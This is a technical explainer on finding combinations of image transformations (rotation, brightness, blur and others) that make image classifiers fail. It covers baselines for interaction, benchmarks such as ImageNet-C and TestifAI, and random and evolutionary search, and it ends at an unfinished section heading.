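# Finding the combinations of image transformations that make classifiers fail

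## What is a failure mode defined by a combination of transformations?

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "beagle". Testers measure how well it works by running it on images whose correct labels they know. Many then alter the images and run it again, because photographs taken in ordinary use can be tilted, dim, blurred or heavily compressed, and a person can usually still tell what is in them.

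A classifier correctly labels a clean photograph of a stop sign. It still outputs "stop sign" when a tester rotates the photograph by 15 degrees, and when the tester darkens the upright original. But when the tester both rotates and darkens the photograph, the classifier outputs "speed limit". A person could still read the sign without trouble, so the correct label has not changed and the last output is a misprediction, meaning an output that differs from the correct label. In a joint-only failure like this one, the classifier is right on the clean image and under each change separately, but wrong under the combination. Other vision models can fail in the same way. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lane detector that works in fog or with motion blur, but fails when the road is both foggy and blurred.

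A failure mode is a stated condition under which a model misclassifies many images, at a rate well above its usual one. "Rotated by 15 degrees and darkened by a third" could be such a condition. A single misread stop sign is weak evidence of one, since every classifier makes some mistakes. To test whether a combination of transformations is a failure mode, a tester needs an exact description of each transformation, a way to write down combinations, and a number to compare with the model's usual performance.

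### The changes and their formulas

A transformation is an operation that turns one image into another. Geometric transformations move pixels, while photometric transformations change pixel values in place.

Rotation, translation (shifting), scaling and shear are all cases of the affine map. With the centre of the image as the origin, the pixel at position (u, v) moves to

u′ = p·u + q·v + t₁
v′ = r·u + s·v + t₂

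For a rotation by an angle θ, p and s are both cos θ, q is −sin θ, r is sin θ, and the shifts t₁ and t₂ are zero. For scaling, p and s are the two stretch factors and the rest are zero. Translation keeps p = s = 1 and uses only t₁ and t₂, while shear keeps p = s = 1 and makes q or r nonzero, which slants the picture. *DeepTest* (2017), a tool for testing models that steer cars, builds its test images with these four operations and also changes brightness and contrast, blurs the image, and adds fog and rain. The same image arithmetic works for classifiers, but they need different scoring because a road scene has no single correct steering angle.

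The formula doesn't specify how to handle positions that fall between pixels or how to fill the corners that a rotation leaves empty. After a 10-degree rotation, a pixel that was 100 places to the right of the centre lands at (98.5, 17.4), where no pixel exists, so the software has to estimate values from neighbouring pixels. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, fill the corners with black, but another option is to reflect the picture at its edge. "Rotate by 10 degrees" can therefore produce slightly different images in two test suites.

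For brightness and contrast the usual formula is

y = a·x + b

where x is the old pixel value and y the new one, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (full intensity). Huamán, in *Changing the contrast and brightness of an image!*, a tutorial for the OpenCV image library, calls a the gain and b the bias; roughly, a controls contrast and b brightness. The result can fall outside the scale, and the software then clips it: anything above 255 becomes 255, anything below 0 becomes 0. The tutorial brightens an underexposed photograph with a = 1.3 and b = 40, and the clouds turn into a white patch. The arithmetic shows why. Every value above 165 comes out as 255, so ninety different shades of bright grey collapse into one.

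A report that gives only "contrast 0.6" does not specify the transformed image, because "contrast" can refer to different operations. With a = 0.6, the formula turns a pixel value of 200 into 120, which lowers the contrast and also darkens the picture. Huamán notes that the image editor GIMP seems to scale values around the centre of the range instead, which would turn the same pixel value into about 171.

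Similarly, a hue change shifts colours along the colour wheel, and a saturation change multiplies their colourfulness. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, noise adds random amounts to pixel values, and compression removes fine detail. These go with the photometric transformations because they do not move objects around the frame.

### Configurations, and accuracy under them

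Most testers pick a few numbered strengths for each transformation, called severity levels, rather than working with every possible angle or gain. Level 0 means they leave the transformation out. A configuration is a choice of one level for each transformation. If the transformations are rotation, blur, and brightness, in that order, the configuration (2, 0, 4) means rotation at level 2, no blur, and brightness at level 4. Levels are not comparable across transformations, so level 3 of fog may hide an object that stays clearly visible at level 3 of brightness.

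Three transformations at six levels each, including 0 (not applied), give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 configurations. Arif and colleagues count one that changes nothing, 15 that apply exactly one transformation, 75 that apply two and 125 that apply all three. Testing the transformations one at a time therefore covers 15 of the 216, or about 7%. A fourth transformation with six levels raises the total to 1,296, the number that *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses.

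To score a configuration, the tester applies it to every image in a test set and counts correct answers. Write σ for the configuration, π_σ(x) for image x after the configuration, M for the classifier, and y₁, …, y_N for the correct labels of the N test images. Accuracy under the configuration is

r(σ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{ M(π_σ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ }

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the number of transformed images that the classifier gets right, and r(σ) is that number as a fraction of all the transformed images. When every level is 0, r(σ) is the clean accuracy.

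Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 clean images right, 930 after rotation, 920 after darkening, and 610 after both. The error rate is 39% under the combination, compared with 5% on clean images, 7% after rotation and 8% after darkening, so the combination defines the failure mode. Now suppose the classifier had gotten only 620 right after darkening alone. Accuracy under the combination is still 61%, but the failure mode is better described as "dark images" because rotation adds little to the error. We therefore need the scores for the individual transformations to interpret a low r(σ) for a combination.

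A configuration also includes the order of the steps, at least where the order changes the image. For example, one step might brighten an image by adding 100 to each pixel, and another might lower the contrast by multiplying each pixel by 0.6. If brightening comes first, a pixel of 200 rises to 300, is clipped to 255, and ends at 153. In the reverse order, it falls to 120 and ends at 220. Part of the difference arises because multiplying last also shrinks the added brightness. Clipping can also erase an edge. If brightening comes first, a neighbouring pixel of 160 rises to 260, is clipped to 255, and also ends at 153, so the edge between the two pixels disappears. In the reverse order, the neighbour ends at 196 and the edge remains.

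Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) clip in this way inside each brightness and contrast step in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) describes their web demonstration, which lets a visitor reorder the same transformations and see how the picture and the classifier's output change. Counting each order separately makes the space larger. Each of the 75 two-transformation configurations becomes two, and each of the 125 three-transformation configurations becomes six, so the total rises from 216 to 1 + 15 + 150 + 750 = 916. Many testers use one fixed order, which is reasonable, but they then have a result only for that order.

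### One bad image, a worst case for each image, one bad configuration

Reports of "failures under combined transformations" can mean three quite different things, and the numbers attached to them are not comparable.

A tester who has found one image that the classifier gets wrong under one configuration, like the stop sign above, has so far found only a misprediction, not a failure mode.

A tester may instead try many configurations on each image and keep whichever one causes an error. Each image gets its own search, so the configuration that makes the classifier mislabel a photograph of a dog may differ from the one that makes it mislabel a photograph of a truck. The score is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every configuration tried.

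Or the tester may apply the same configuration to all the images and find that accuracy collapses. In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) explicitly search for one sequence of transformations that lowers accuracy across the whole set, rather than for harmful changes tailored to single images.

An invented example with four images and four configurations shows how much the worst case for each image can differ from the worst single configuration.

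| Configuration | Image A | Image B | Image C | Image D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate 10°, darken slightly | wrong | right | right | right | 75% |
| Rotate 20°, darken slightly | right | wrong | right | right | 75% |
| Rotate 10°, darken strongly | right | right | wrong | right | 75% |
| Rotate 20°, darken strongly | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |

The classifier misclassifies every image in this table under at least one configuration, so accuracy in the worst case for each image is 0%. But accuracy is at least 75% under every configuration, so no single condition stands out as one to avoid. Suppose a second table has "wrong" in every cell of the bottom row and "right" everywhere else. Accuracy in the worst case for each image is still 0%, but now the failures share a condition, because the classifier misclassifies every image when a 20-degree rotation is combined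 with strong darkening.

In symbols, the two scores differ in where the minimum stands:

worst case for each image: (1/N) · Σᵢ min_σ 1{ M(π_σ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ }
worst single configuration: min_σ (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{ M(π_σ(xᵢ)) = yᵢ }

The upper score can never exceed the lower one, and it may be far below it. For example, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 rotations and 5 shifts in each of two directions, or 775 combinations per image. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3%, so nearly every image had at least one small rotation and shift that led to an error. But applying any single combination to every image may not bring accuracy anywhere near 3%. Engstrom and colleagues also report that accuracy under a randomly chosen transformation is much higher than in the worst case.

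A collapse in accuracy is a failure mode by itself only when it occurs under one shared configuration. A search that picks a configuration for each image separately can still lead to a failure mode. If the configurations it picks for hundreds of images cluster, say around a 25-degree rotation with a shift to the left, the tester can apply that configuration to images not used in the search and compute r(σ). If accuracy stays low, the configuration is a failure mode. If accuracy recovers, the search had found many separate weaknesses.

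### Why testing began with single changes

ImageNet-C, the best-known benchmark in this area, applies corruptions one at a time, not in combination. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, using the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 altered versions of the validation set.

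Researchers had been testing on distortions of their own choosing, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a common test so that nobody could change the standard or report only favorable results. They also wanted to measure average performance on changes that happen in ordinary photography, while most robustness research at the time looked for the worst tiny change an attacker could design. Single changes suit that purpose because there are few enough to test them all, and the cause of any drop in accuracy is clear. For each type of change, they add up a classifier's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network, to adjust for some types being harder than others, as fog is harder than brightness. The overall score is the mean of the 15 ratios, as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7.

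Including combinations would have made ImageNet-C much larger. Its 15 corruption types at five levels give 75 single corruptions but 2,625 pairs, even if order is ignored. Without combinations, ImageNet-C contains only configurations with one nonzero level, and averaging results over those cannot show how a classifier performs on the rest. The classifier in the earlier example got 930 images right after rotation, 920 after darkening and 610 after both. A second classifier could match it on each single change and get 900 right after both, but a test of single changes would rank the two equal. Arif and colleagues make the same criticism in *TESTNAV*, calling ImageNet-C a rigorous baseline for single perturbations that cannot capture interactions.

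Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that people are not confused even by new combinations of corruptions, but their benchmark applies corruptions one at a time, so it doesn't test whether classifiers share this ability. They do save the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little compression. This is a combination of sorts, but it is mild and the compression level is fixed.

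ImageNet-C remains a standard test. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a training method for robustness, evaluates classifiers on it and two successors. One successor adds 10 corruptions, and the other adds 12 that imitate effects in three-dimensional scenes. Both extend the list of corruption types, which is different from combining types with one another.

Even in vision models trained on large modern datasets, single image changes can have a marked effect, so combinations are not the only concern. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, April 2026) covers six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2 families. A vision foundation model turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that other programs can use for classification and many other tasks. The researchers applied nine common perturbations at strengths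 meant to match realistic editing, then measured how far the embeddings of each image's altered versions spread out. They generally found a marked spread. Larger models were more stable than smaller ones in the DINO v2 family, but mostly less stable in the CLIP family.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two classifiers on ImageNet and on Food101, a collection of food photographs, averaged over the strengths of each perturbation. One classifier matches CLIP's image embeddings to the text of each label without further training ("zero-shot"). The other adds a single trained layer on top of DINO v2 (a "linear probe").

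| Perturbation | CLIP, ImageNet | DINO v2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINO v2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| JPEG compression | 65.1 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| Brightness | 66.3 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 90.8 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| Defocus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 63.5 | 85.0 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| Fog | 66.0 | 86.1 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
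| Frost | 61.4 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 89.7 |
| Glass blur | 59.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 87.3 |

Accuracy falls in every cell, but by very different amounts. Contrast lowers the DINO v2 classifier's accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.2 points. Glass blur lowers the CLIP classifier's accuracy by 9.4 points on the same images, and frost lowers it by 12.7 points on Food101. These figures are averages over mild and severe settings, so they understate the drops at the severe ones. Both model families are several years old, and the newest models may do better. Still, these are capable classifiers, and a single ordinary change can make them noticeably less accurate. The nine perturbations form 36 pairs, none of which Liu and colleagues tested.

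## Do transformations do more harm together than separately?

Two transformations applied together usually lower a classifier's accuracy more than either one alone. This is unsurprising, because if a classifier misclassifies some images when they are rotated and others when they are darkened, it will often misclassify both groups when the images are rotated and darkened. Transformations do more harm together than separately only if the classifier also misclassifies images that it gets right under each transformation alone. To find out whether this happens, a tester needs to know what accuracy to expect if it doesn't.

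### The accuracy to expect without any interaction

Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean images correctly, but gets only 90 of them right under transformation A and 80 under transformation B, so A breaks 10 images and B breaks 20. If A and B do not interact, meaning that the combination breaks an image exactly when at least one of them breaks it alone, then accuracy under the combination depends only on how many images both break.

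| Overlap | Images that both A and B break | Images that at least one breaks | Accuracy under the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| B breaks every image that A breaks | 10 | 20 | 0.80 |
| A and B break images independently | 2 | 28 | 0.72 |
| A and B break entirely different images | 0 | 30 | 0.70 |

The usual baseline is independence, meaning that A breaks one image in ten whether or not B also breaks it. If 80 of 100 images survive B, then 72 survive both transformations, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

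More generally, assume a classifier has perfect accuracy on clean images, accuracy a under A alone, and accuracy b under B alone. If A and B don't interact, its accuracy under both is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b.

A result below 0.70 therefore proves that joint-only failures exist. If the classifier gets only 60 images right under the combination, at least 10 of the images it gets right under each transformation alone must fail under the two together. A result above 0.80 proves that repairs happen, because the classifier must get some images right under the combination that it gets wrong under B alone. For example, brightening can repair a photograph that is too dark.

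A result between 0.70 and 0.80 proves neither and rules out neither. Suppose A and B break entirely different images, so that 70 of 100 images survive both separately. The combination could break 20 of those 70 and repair 22 of the other 30. Accuracy would then be 0.72, exactly the independence baseline, despite 20 joint-only failures.

Accuracy under the combination can also differ from the product of the separate accuracies without any interaction, because some images are harder than others. If the classifier never fails on the easy half of the images, and A and B independently make it fail on 20% and 40% of the hard half, the accuracies under A and B are again 0.9 and 0.8. Under the combination, the classifier gets all of the easy half right and 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the hard half, or 74% overall. That is two points above the product, 72%, although the transformations do not interact on any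 image. Most real test sets mix easy and hard images, so without interaction we should expect accuracy somewhat above the product.

### Clean errors, and counting image by image

Real classifiers also get some clean images wrong, and multiplying the raw accuracies counts those errors twice. If clean accuracy is 0.90 and neither transformation changes any output, accuracy is 0.90 under each transformation and 0.90 under both. The product predicts 0.81. Dividing by the clean accuracy fixes this:

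expected accuracy = (accuracy under A × accuracy under B) / clean accuracy

For k transformations, the divisor is the clean accuracy raised to the power k − 1. The formula assumes that if the classifier misclassifies a clean image, it also misclassifies the transformed versions.

The two classifiers compared earlier both got 950 of 1,000 clean images right, 930 after rotation and 920 after darkening. One of them got 900 right after both transformations. This is almost exactly what independence predicts, since the corrected baseline is 901. The raw product is 856, which would make this classifier look unusually good at handling the combination. The other classifier got 610 right. It made 50, 70 and 80 errors on the clean, rotated and darkened images, or 200 in total, so it got at least 800 images right in all three runs. It got at least 190 of those wrong under the combination.

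Accuracies can give only such a lower limit. But the tester has already run the classifier four times on every image, and can get the exact number by keeping the answers for each image instead of only the totals:

joint-only share = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{ image i is right when clean, right under A, right under B, and wrong under both }

Testers should count joint-only failures image by image and treat the product as a rough guide. Counting them requires no assumptions about independence or overlap and automatically excludes clean errors. The same records also give the number of repairs.

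With three transformations, the count needs eight runs per image: one clean, three singles, three pairs and the triple. Without the pairs, a tester could blame all three transformations for a failure that two of them already cause. If the software draws fresh random noise for each run, the classifier may get an image right under noise alone and wrong under noise plus blur only because the second draw was worse. Using the same random seed for both runs avoids this, and repeating the count with several seeds shows how much it varies by chance.

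Transformations that don't change a classifier's output separately can change it together, even if their effects simply add up. A classifier gives every label a score and outputs the label with the highest one. If "stop sign" leads by 10 points, a rotation that reduces the lead by 6 doesn't change the output, and neither does a darkening that reduces it by 7. Together they reduce it by 13, which is more than the lead, so another label gets the highest score.

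### Early tests of combinations

*Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (Dai and Berleant, 2021) presents one of the early benchmarks with pairs of changes. One of its 69 sets of CIFAR-10 images is clean, and the others have one or two changes. The changes are rotation by 30 or 60 degrees in either direction, Gaussian noise, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Both kinds of noise come in three strengths. The pairs combine salt-and-pepper noise with either Gaussian noise or rotation, in both orders.

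They trained three networks, AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG-19, separately on each of nine sets of 500 images: a clean set, four with one change and four with two. They then tested the 27 classifiers on all 69 sets. Besides mean accuracy, they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the 69 accuracies as a percentage of their mean. A low value means accuracy varies little from set to set. The table averages the results over the three networks.

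| Training images | Mean accuracy (%) | Coefficient of variation (%) | Lowest accuracy on any set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.31 | 2.94 | 85.01 |
| One change | 87.10 | 1.82 | 84.76 |
| Two changes | 87.36 | 1.42 | 85.4 |

(The paper's text gives the bottom right figure as 89.57%, but its results for the individual classifiers average 85.4%.)

Dai and Berleant conclude that training on images with two changes makes classifiers more robust, but the evidence is mixed. Such training raised AlexNet's mean accuracy from 85.25% to about 89.2% but lowered ResNet50's from 88.56% to about 83.1%. A low coefficient of variation can also be worthless, since a classifier can become consistently worse. After training on clean images, ResNet50 scored at least 85.46% on every set. After training on salt-and-pepper noise followed by Gaussian noise, its coefficient of variation was only 0.12%, but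 it never scored above 82.18%.

The benchmark went beyond single changes, but its published results cannot show whether two changes interact. They summarise each classifier's accuracy over all 69 sets and do not give its accuracy on, for example, images with both a 30-degree rotation and mild noise. A comparison with the baseline requires that figure, as well as the figures for the rotation alone and the noise alone.

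Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, came closer to the question by training classifiers on single corruptions and testing them on combinations they had never seen. The seven training conditions were clean images and six corruptions, each at one fixed strength: a contrast change, Gaussian blur, impulse noise (random pixels replaced), inverted colours, rotation by 90 degrees, and a swirl. They tested the classifiers on 160 combinations: all 30 ordered pairs, 40 ordered triples, and 30 combinations each of four, five and six corruptions. They ran the experiment on each of three datasets: handwritten characters, CIFAR-10, and photographs of 388 people's faces.

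With ordinary training, the classifiers were nearly as accurate on each single corruption as a classifier trained and tested on clean images. On pairs of corruptions, they were less accurate than that classifier but still far above chance. Accuracy fell further with each added corruption, and with five or six it was rarely better than guessing.

Much of that decline may come from images that are hard for anyone to read. An image that is blurred, noisy and swirled has lost information. But inverting the colours and rotating by 90 degrees are both reversible, so an image with both changes still contains every detail of the original. Ordinary training didn't reach the ceiling on any pair, including the reversible ones. The same classifiers came close to the ceiling on each corruption alone, so any large shortfall on a pair must consist mostly of joint-only failures. Mason and colleagues plot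 accuracies but don't count these failures, so their exact share is unknown.

One of the two other training methods they tried encouraged invariance, which means making the network represent an image in the same way whether it is clean, blurred or rotated. This brought only small gains, even though a network that ignores blur and ignores rotation ought to ignore both at once. The researchers also measured how similarly each network's internal units responded to the different single corruptions, and found that this mostly did not correlate with accuracy on combinations.

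In the other, modular method, the researchers first trained a network on clean images and froze it. For each corruption, they then trained a small module to turn the network's internal representation of a corrupted image back into that of the clean one. For an image with blur and inverted colours, they ran both modules in sequence. This method had higher mean accuracy than the other two in every comparison except those with pairs of corruptions on the face photographs.

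The method has a large practical drawback, because someone has to tell the network which corruptions each image contains. Its advantage is also less certain than the title suggests. Mason and colleagues ran each experiment from three random starting points and chose the most instructive one for the main results. From another starting point, the modular network did much worse on faces, mainly because the procedure placed the modules at different depths in the network.

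For testers, the results with ordinary training matter most. A classifier trained on every corruption in a benchmark of single changes can score near its clean accuracy on all of them, but it may still do markedly worse when two are combined.

### Predicting triples from singles and pairs

Running every combination soon takes a lot of computation. In *TestifAI*, Arif and colleagues try to avoid most of it by measuring the small combinations and predicting the large ones. They sort configurations by order, the number of active transformations. With three transformations at six levels each, including off, TestifAI runs the clean test, the 15 singles and the 75 pairs (91 of the 216 configurations) and estimates the 125 triples.

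If the transformations act independently, the singles are enough. Arif and colleagues give the example of three single accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which predict 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for a pair and 0.504 for the triple. To check for independence, they propose a chi-squared test that compares the measured accuracy of each pair with the product of its singles. Write r̂ for the measured accuracy, r for the predicted one and N for the number of images. Each pair contributes

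(r̂ − r)² / ( r·(1 − r) / N )

which is the squared gap divided by the variance that chance alone would produce. With 1,000 images, a prediction of 0.72 and a measurement of 0.68, the contribution is about 7.9. A pair that deviates only by chance contributes about 1 on average. The 75 pairs together should therefore total around 75 if the transformations are independent, and a total above about 96 would occur only 5% of the time.

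The test has several weaknesses as a test of interaction:

- It multiplies raw accuracies, so it counts clean errors twice. One of the models in the study has a clean accuracy of 82.2%. For two transformations that have no effect on it at all, the product predicts 67.6%, and the test would report a strong dependence between them.
- Squaring the gap hides its direction. A pair that does less harm than the product predicts raises the total just as much as one that does more.
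- With 10,000 images, chance moves an accuracy of 0.72 by only about half a percentage point. The mixture of easy and hard images alone can push accuracy further from the product than that, so the test will probably reject independence for many classifiers that show no interaction.

Arif and colleagues also suggest that if all three pairs in a triple pass, the triple is likely to be independent too, but this need not hold. Divide the images into four equal groups, and let A break groups 1 and 2, B break groups 1 and 3, and C break groups 1 and 4. Each transformation leaves half the images intact and each pair leaves a quarter, as independence predicts. Independence also predicts that the triple will leave an eighth, but it leaves none, because every group fails under at least one of the three.

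The study does not report the outcome of the chi-squared test for any model. Its results come from a second method that does not assume independence.

That method is a random forest, a standard prediction technique that averages the estimates of many decision trees, in this case 100. Each tree reaches its estimate through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the blur level is above 2. The training data contain one row for every image tested under a single transformation or a pair, and each row records only the severity levels and whether the classifier was right. Given the severity levels of a triple, but not the image, the forest estimates the classifier's accuracy.

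To save more time, TestifAI can stop a test early. It runs the images in batches of 100 and stops once accuracy changes by less than half a percentage point from batch to batch over a window of three. This is fine for estimating accuracy, but counting joint-only failures requires testing the same images under every configuration, and with early stopping, different configurations may stop after different numbers of images.

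Arif and colleagues tried the method on five models. The table lists the transformations in the same order as the study, which used the first three to predict triples and all four to predict quadruples. An inference is one run of the model on one input. The last column gives the saving for triples compared with running all 216 configurations in full.

| Task | Test inputs | Clean accuracy (%) | Transformations | Inferences saved (%) |
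|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10,000 | 98.4 | brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear | 72.7 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10,000 | 94.7 | shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast | 61.6 |
| Objects in driving scenes | 1,000 | 82.2 | translation, scale, contrast, brightness | 73.2 |
| German traffic signs | 12,630 | 97.6 | darkening, video coding errors, Gaussian blur, exposure | 83 |
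| Pairs of questions (text) | 1,000 | 91.2 | synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation | 58 |

Skipping the triples alone saves 58%, since 125 of the 216 configurations are triples. Any further savings come from early stopping, which added none on the text task. The study's summary gives the rounded range, 60–80%. Only the digit, small-photograph and traffic-sign tasks are image classification. The driving model finds and labels several objects in a scene, and the text model classifies pairs of questions by whether they mean the same thing. Results from these two models show that the method is general, but they count for less in a report on image classifiers.

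To judge the predictions, Arif and colleagues also ran every configuration in full. An error here is the predicted accuracy minus the measured one, so a positive error means that the forest was too optimistic. (They use the same formula but describe a positive error as pessimistic, which is the wrong way round.)

On CIFAR-10 and on the text task, all the errors were within 5 percentage points. Across the five tasks, more than 90% were within 10 points. That figure slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because it covers all 216 configurations, including the 91 used to train the forest. If all the larger errors fell on triples, about 17% of the triples could be off by more than 10 points. (The study reports 126 unseen triples, but one of these is the clean test, so the correct number is 125.) Arif and colleagues also used some measured triples to choose the forest's settings, a slight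 advantage that a tester without such results would not have.

Averages over many configurations are easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel. The study's headline figure for such averages is an error below 7%. But for one of the models, the error in the average reached 10.9 points over the 27 triples where all three levels are 3 or higher, which is where a tester would most expect to find a failure mode.

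These triples are difficult because of how decision trees work. Once a tree has split the data to isolate rows where two transformations are active, every remaining training row has the third at level 0, because the forest never trained on triples. The tree therefore has no information about the third transformation's added effect. Every prediction is an average of results with at most two active transformations, so the forest cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest in its training data. The measured accuracies spread further downward as more transformations are combined. If a triple lowers accuracy far more than any pair does, the forest will fail to predict that drop.

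On CIFAR-10, every triple scored within 5 points of an estimate built entirely from smaller combinations. For that classifier and those three transformations (shot noise, brightness and JPEG compression), adding the third transformation therefore had about the effect that the smaller combinations predicted. The result doesn't show whether the pairs were worse than their singles, because the pairs were used to build the estimate. Arif and colleagues do not report how well the product of single accuracies would have predicted the same triples, which would have helped to settle that.

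The errors were larger and more variable for digits and traffic signs than for driving scenes and text, even though the digit and sign tasks had at least ten times as many test inputs. More images do not help if the effect of a combination is hard to predict. Arif and colleagues attribute the difference to how steadily accuracy declines. Some transformations in the driving and text tasks may have had little or no effect, which is easy to predict. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI can be wrong when combining three or more transformations has effects that testing them singly and in pairs does not reveal. Some of the severe triples may also contain images too damaged to recognise, and the same forest method can estimate how much a configuration degrades the images.

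Training on the singles and pairs is still better than training on the same number of configurations chosen at random. Arif and colleagues compared the two approaches ten times for each training size, and choosing singles and pairs gave lower errors with less data. The saving is larger with four transformations than with three, because only 171 of the 1,296 configurations (13%) have two or fewer active transformations, and the average error was no worse.

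In the experiments with four transformations, adding a modest number of measured triples to the training data reduced the errors further. Arif and colleagues recommend setting aside a small budget for such tests when a tester suspects strong higher-order effects, but they leave automatic detection of those effects to future work. Testers could sensibly start with triples that combine high levels of all three transformations, especially where the classifier already does badly on the pairs, because the forest is most likely to overestimate the classifier's performance there. A few direct measurements can show by how much.

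## Which combination hurts a whole set of images most?

A tester with 216 configurations can run them all and pick the one with the lowest accuracy, but running billions is impossible. Predictions from single transformations and pairs are also least reliable for severe combinations. The tester can instead search by running a limited number of configurations on the whole image set and keeping the most harmful one. In 2019, Volpi and Murino formulated this search as an optimisation problem and tried two ways of solving it.

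### The size of the search space

Volpi and Murino start from a list of pairs, each consisting of a transformation and a level, such as "contrast × 0.6". Their full list has ten transformations:

- Brightness, contrast, colour (saturation), sharpness, autocontrast and solarize have 20 levels each. Autocontrast stretches the pixel values to fill the whole scale, and solarize inverts all values above a threshold.
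- Three more add a constant to the red, green or blue values, with 30 levels each.
- Conversion to greyscale has one level.

That makes 6 × 20 + 3 × 30 + 1 = 211 pairs. A configuration is a sequence of N pairs (an "N-tuple"), which the software applies one after another. Order matters, and a pair can occur more than once, so there are 211^N sequences:

211³ = 9,393,931
211⁵ ≈ 418 billion

The goal is to find the sequence of transformations that gives the classifier its lowest accuracy across the image set. This is the worst single configuration defined earlier, but chosen from a far larger space. The search requires only the classifier's outputs, so a tester can look for weaknesses in a commercial model without seeing its internals.

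Trying every three-step sequence on 1,000 images would require 9.4 billion classifications. At 10,000 classifications a second, that would take about 11 days, and trying every five-step sequence would take more than 1,300 years.

### Random search

The simplest method is to draw a sequence at random, apply it to every image, record the accuracy, and repeat. After K draws, the tester keeps the sequence with the lowest accuracy.

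If a tester would be satisfied with any of the most harmful 0.1% of sequences, a few thousand random draws will probably find one. Each draw misses that group with probability 0.999, so K draws all miss it with probability 0.999^K. This is 37% for 1,000 draws and 0.7% for 5,000, however many sequences there are in total. But 0.1% of 9.4 million is about 9,400 sequences, and the worst of them may do far more harm than the rest.

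Random draws also show how common harmful sequences are. Volpi and Murino drew 10,000 three-step sequences for a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST. The network stayed accurate on many of them, but a small share caused severe failures. An average over random combinations can hide these failures, so it is worth reporting both the lowest accuracy and the share of configurations that do serious harm. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, tests 133 settings of single changes. It reports the largest drop in accuracy and the share of settings that lower a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean value. Both measures would work equally well for classifiers tested on combinations.

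### Evolutionary search

Random search makes no use of its earlier results. If darkening followed by a contrast change has just halved the accuracy, the next draw is no more likely to include either step. A genetic algorithm does use them, by building new sequences from parts of harmful ones. The version that Volpi and Murino use works as follows:

1. **Start.** Draw 10 random sequences and measure the accuracy under each on the whole image set.
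2. **Selection.** Draw two groups of five from these sequences, with probabilities proportional to 1/accuracy. If the choice were among three sequences with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 30%, their chances would be 18%, 27% and 55%.
3. **Crossover.** Pair each sequence in one group with a sequence in the other, cut both at the same random point, and swap the parts after the cut. The five pairs give 10 new sequences.
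4. **Mutation.** Replace each step, with probability 0.1, by a random pair from the list.
5. **Repeat.** Measure the accuracy under the new sequences, record the lowest value so far, and return to selection.

Here is an invented crossover of two three-step sequences, with the cut after step 1:

| Sequence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | contrast × 0.6 | red + 30 | sharpness × 1.4 |
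| Parent B | colour × 0.7 | brightness × 0.8 | contrast × 0.6 |
| Child 1 | contrast × 0.6 | brightness × 0.8 | contrast × 0.6 |
| Child 2 | colour × 0.7 | red + 30 | sharpness × 1.4 |

Child 1 lowers the contrast twice, to about 36% of the original, and also darkens the image. It may well do more harm than either parent. Child 2 may do less harm, in which case selection will tend to drop it in the next round.

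Crossover can only rearrange steps that are already present. Ten three-step sequences contain at most 30 of the 211 pairs, so the search needs mutation to bring in the others. At a mutation rate of 0.1, about 73% of three-step sequences and 59% of five-step sequences stay unchanged.

One run measures 10 sequences at the start and 10 in each of the 99 later rounds, for a total of 1,000 configurations. On the digit classifier, evolution needed only about 310 measurements, averaged over six runs, to find a sequence that lowered accuracy below the cutoff for the worst 0.1% of random sequences. Drawing 310 sequences at random would have about a 27% chance of finding one in that group.

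The algorithm could probably be more efficient. When it mutates "contrast × 0.6", it is no more likely to pick a slightly different contrast level than a change to the blue values. Neighbouring levels usually have similar effects, so it would make sense to also try small adjustments to sequences that are already harmful. Volpi and Murino list better search methods as future work.

### How far accuracy fell

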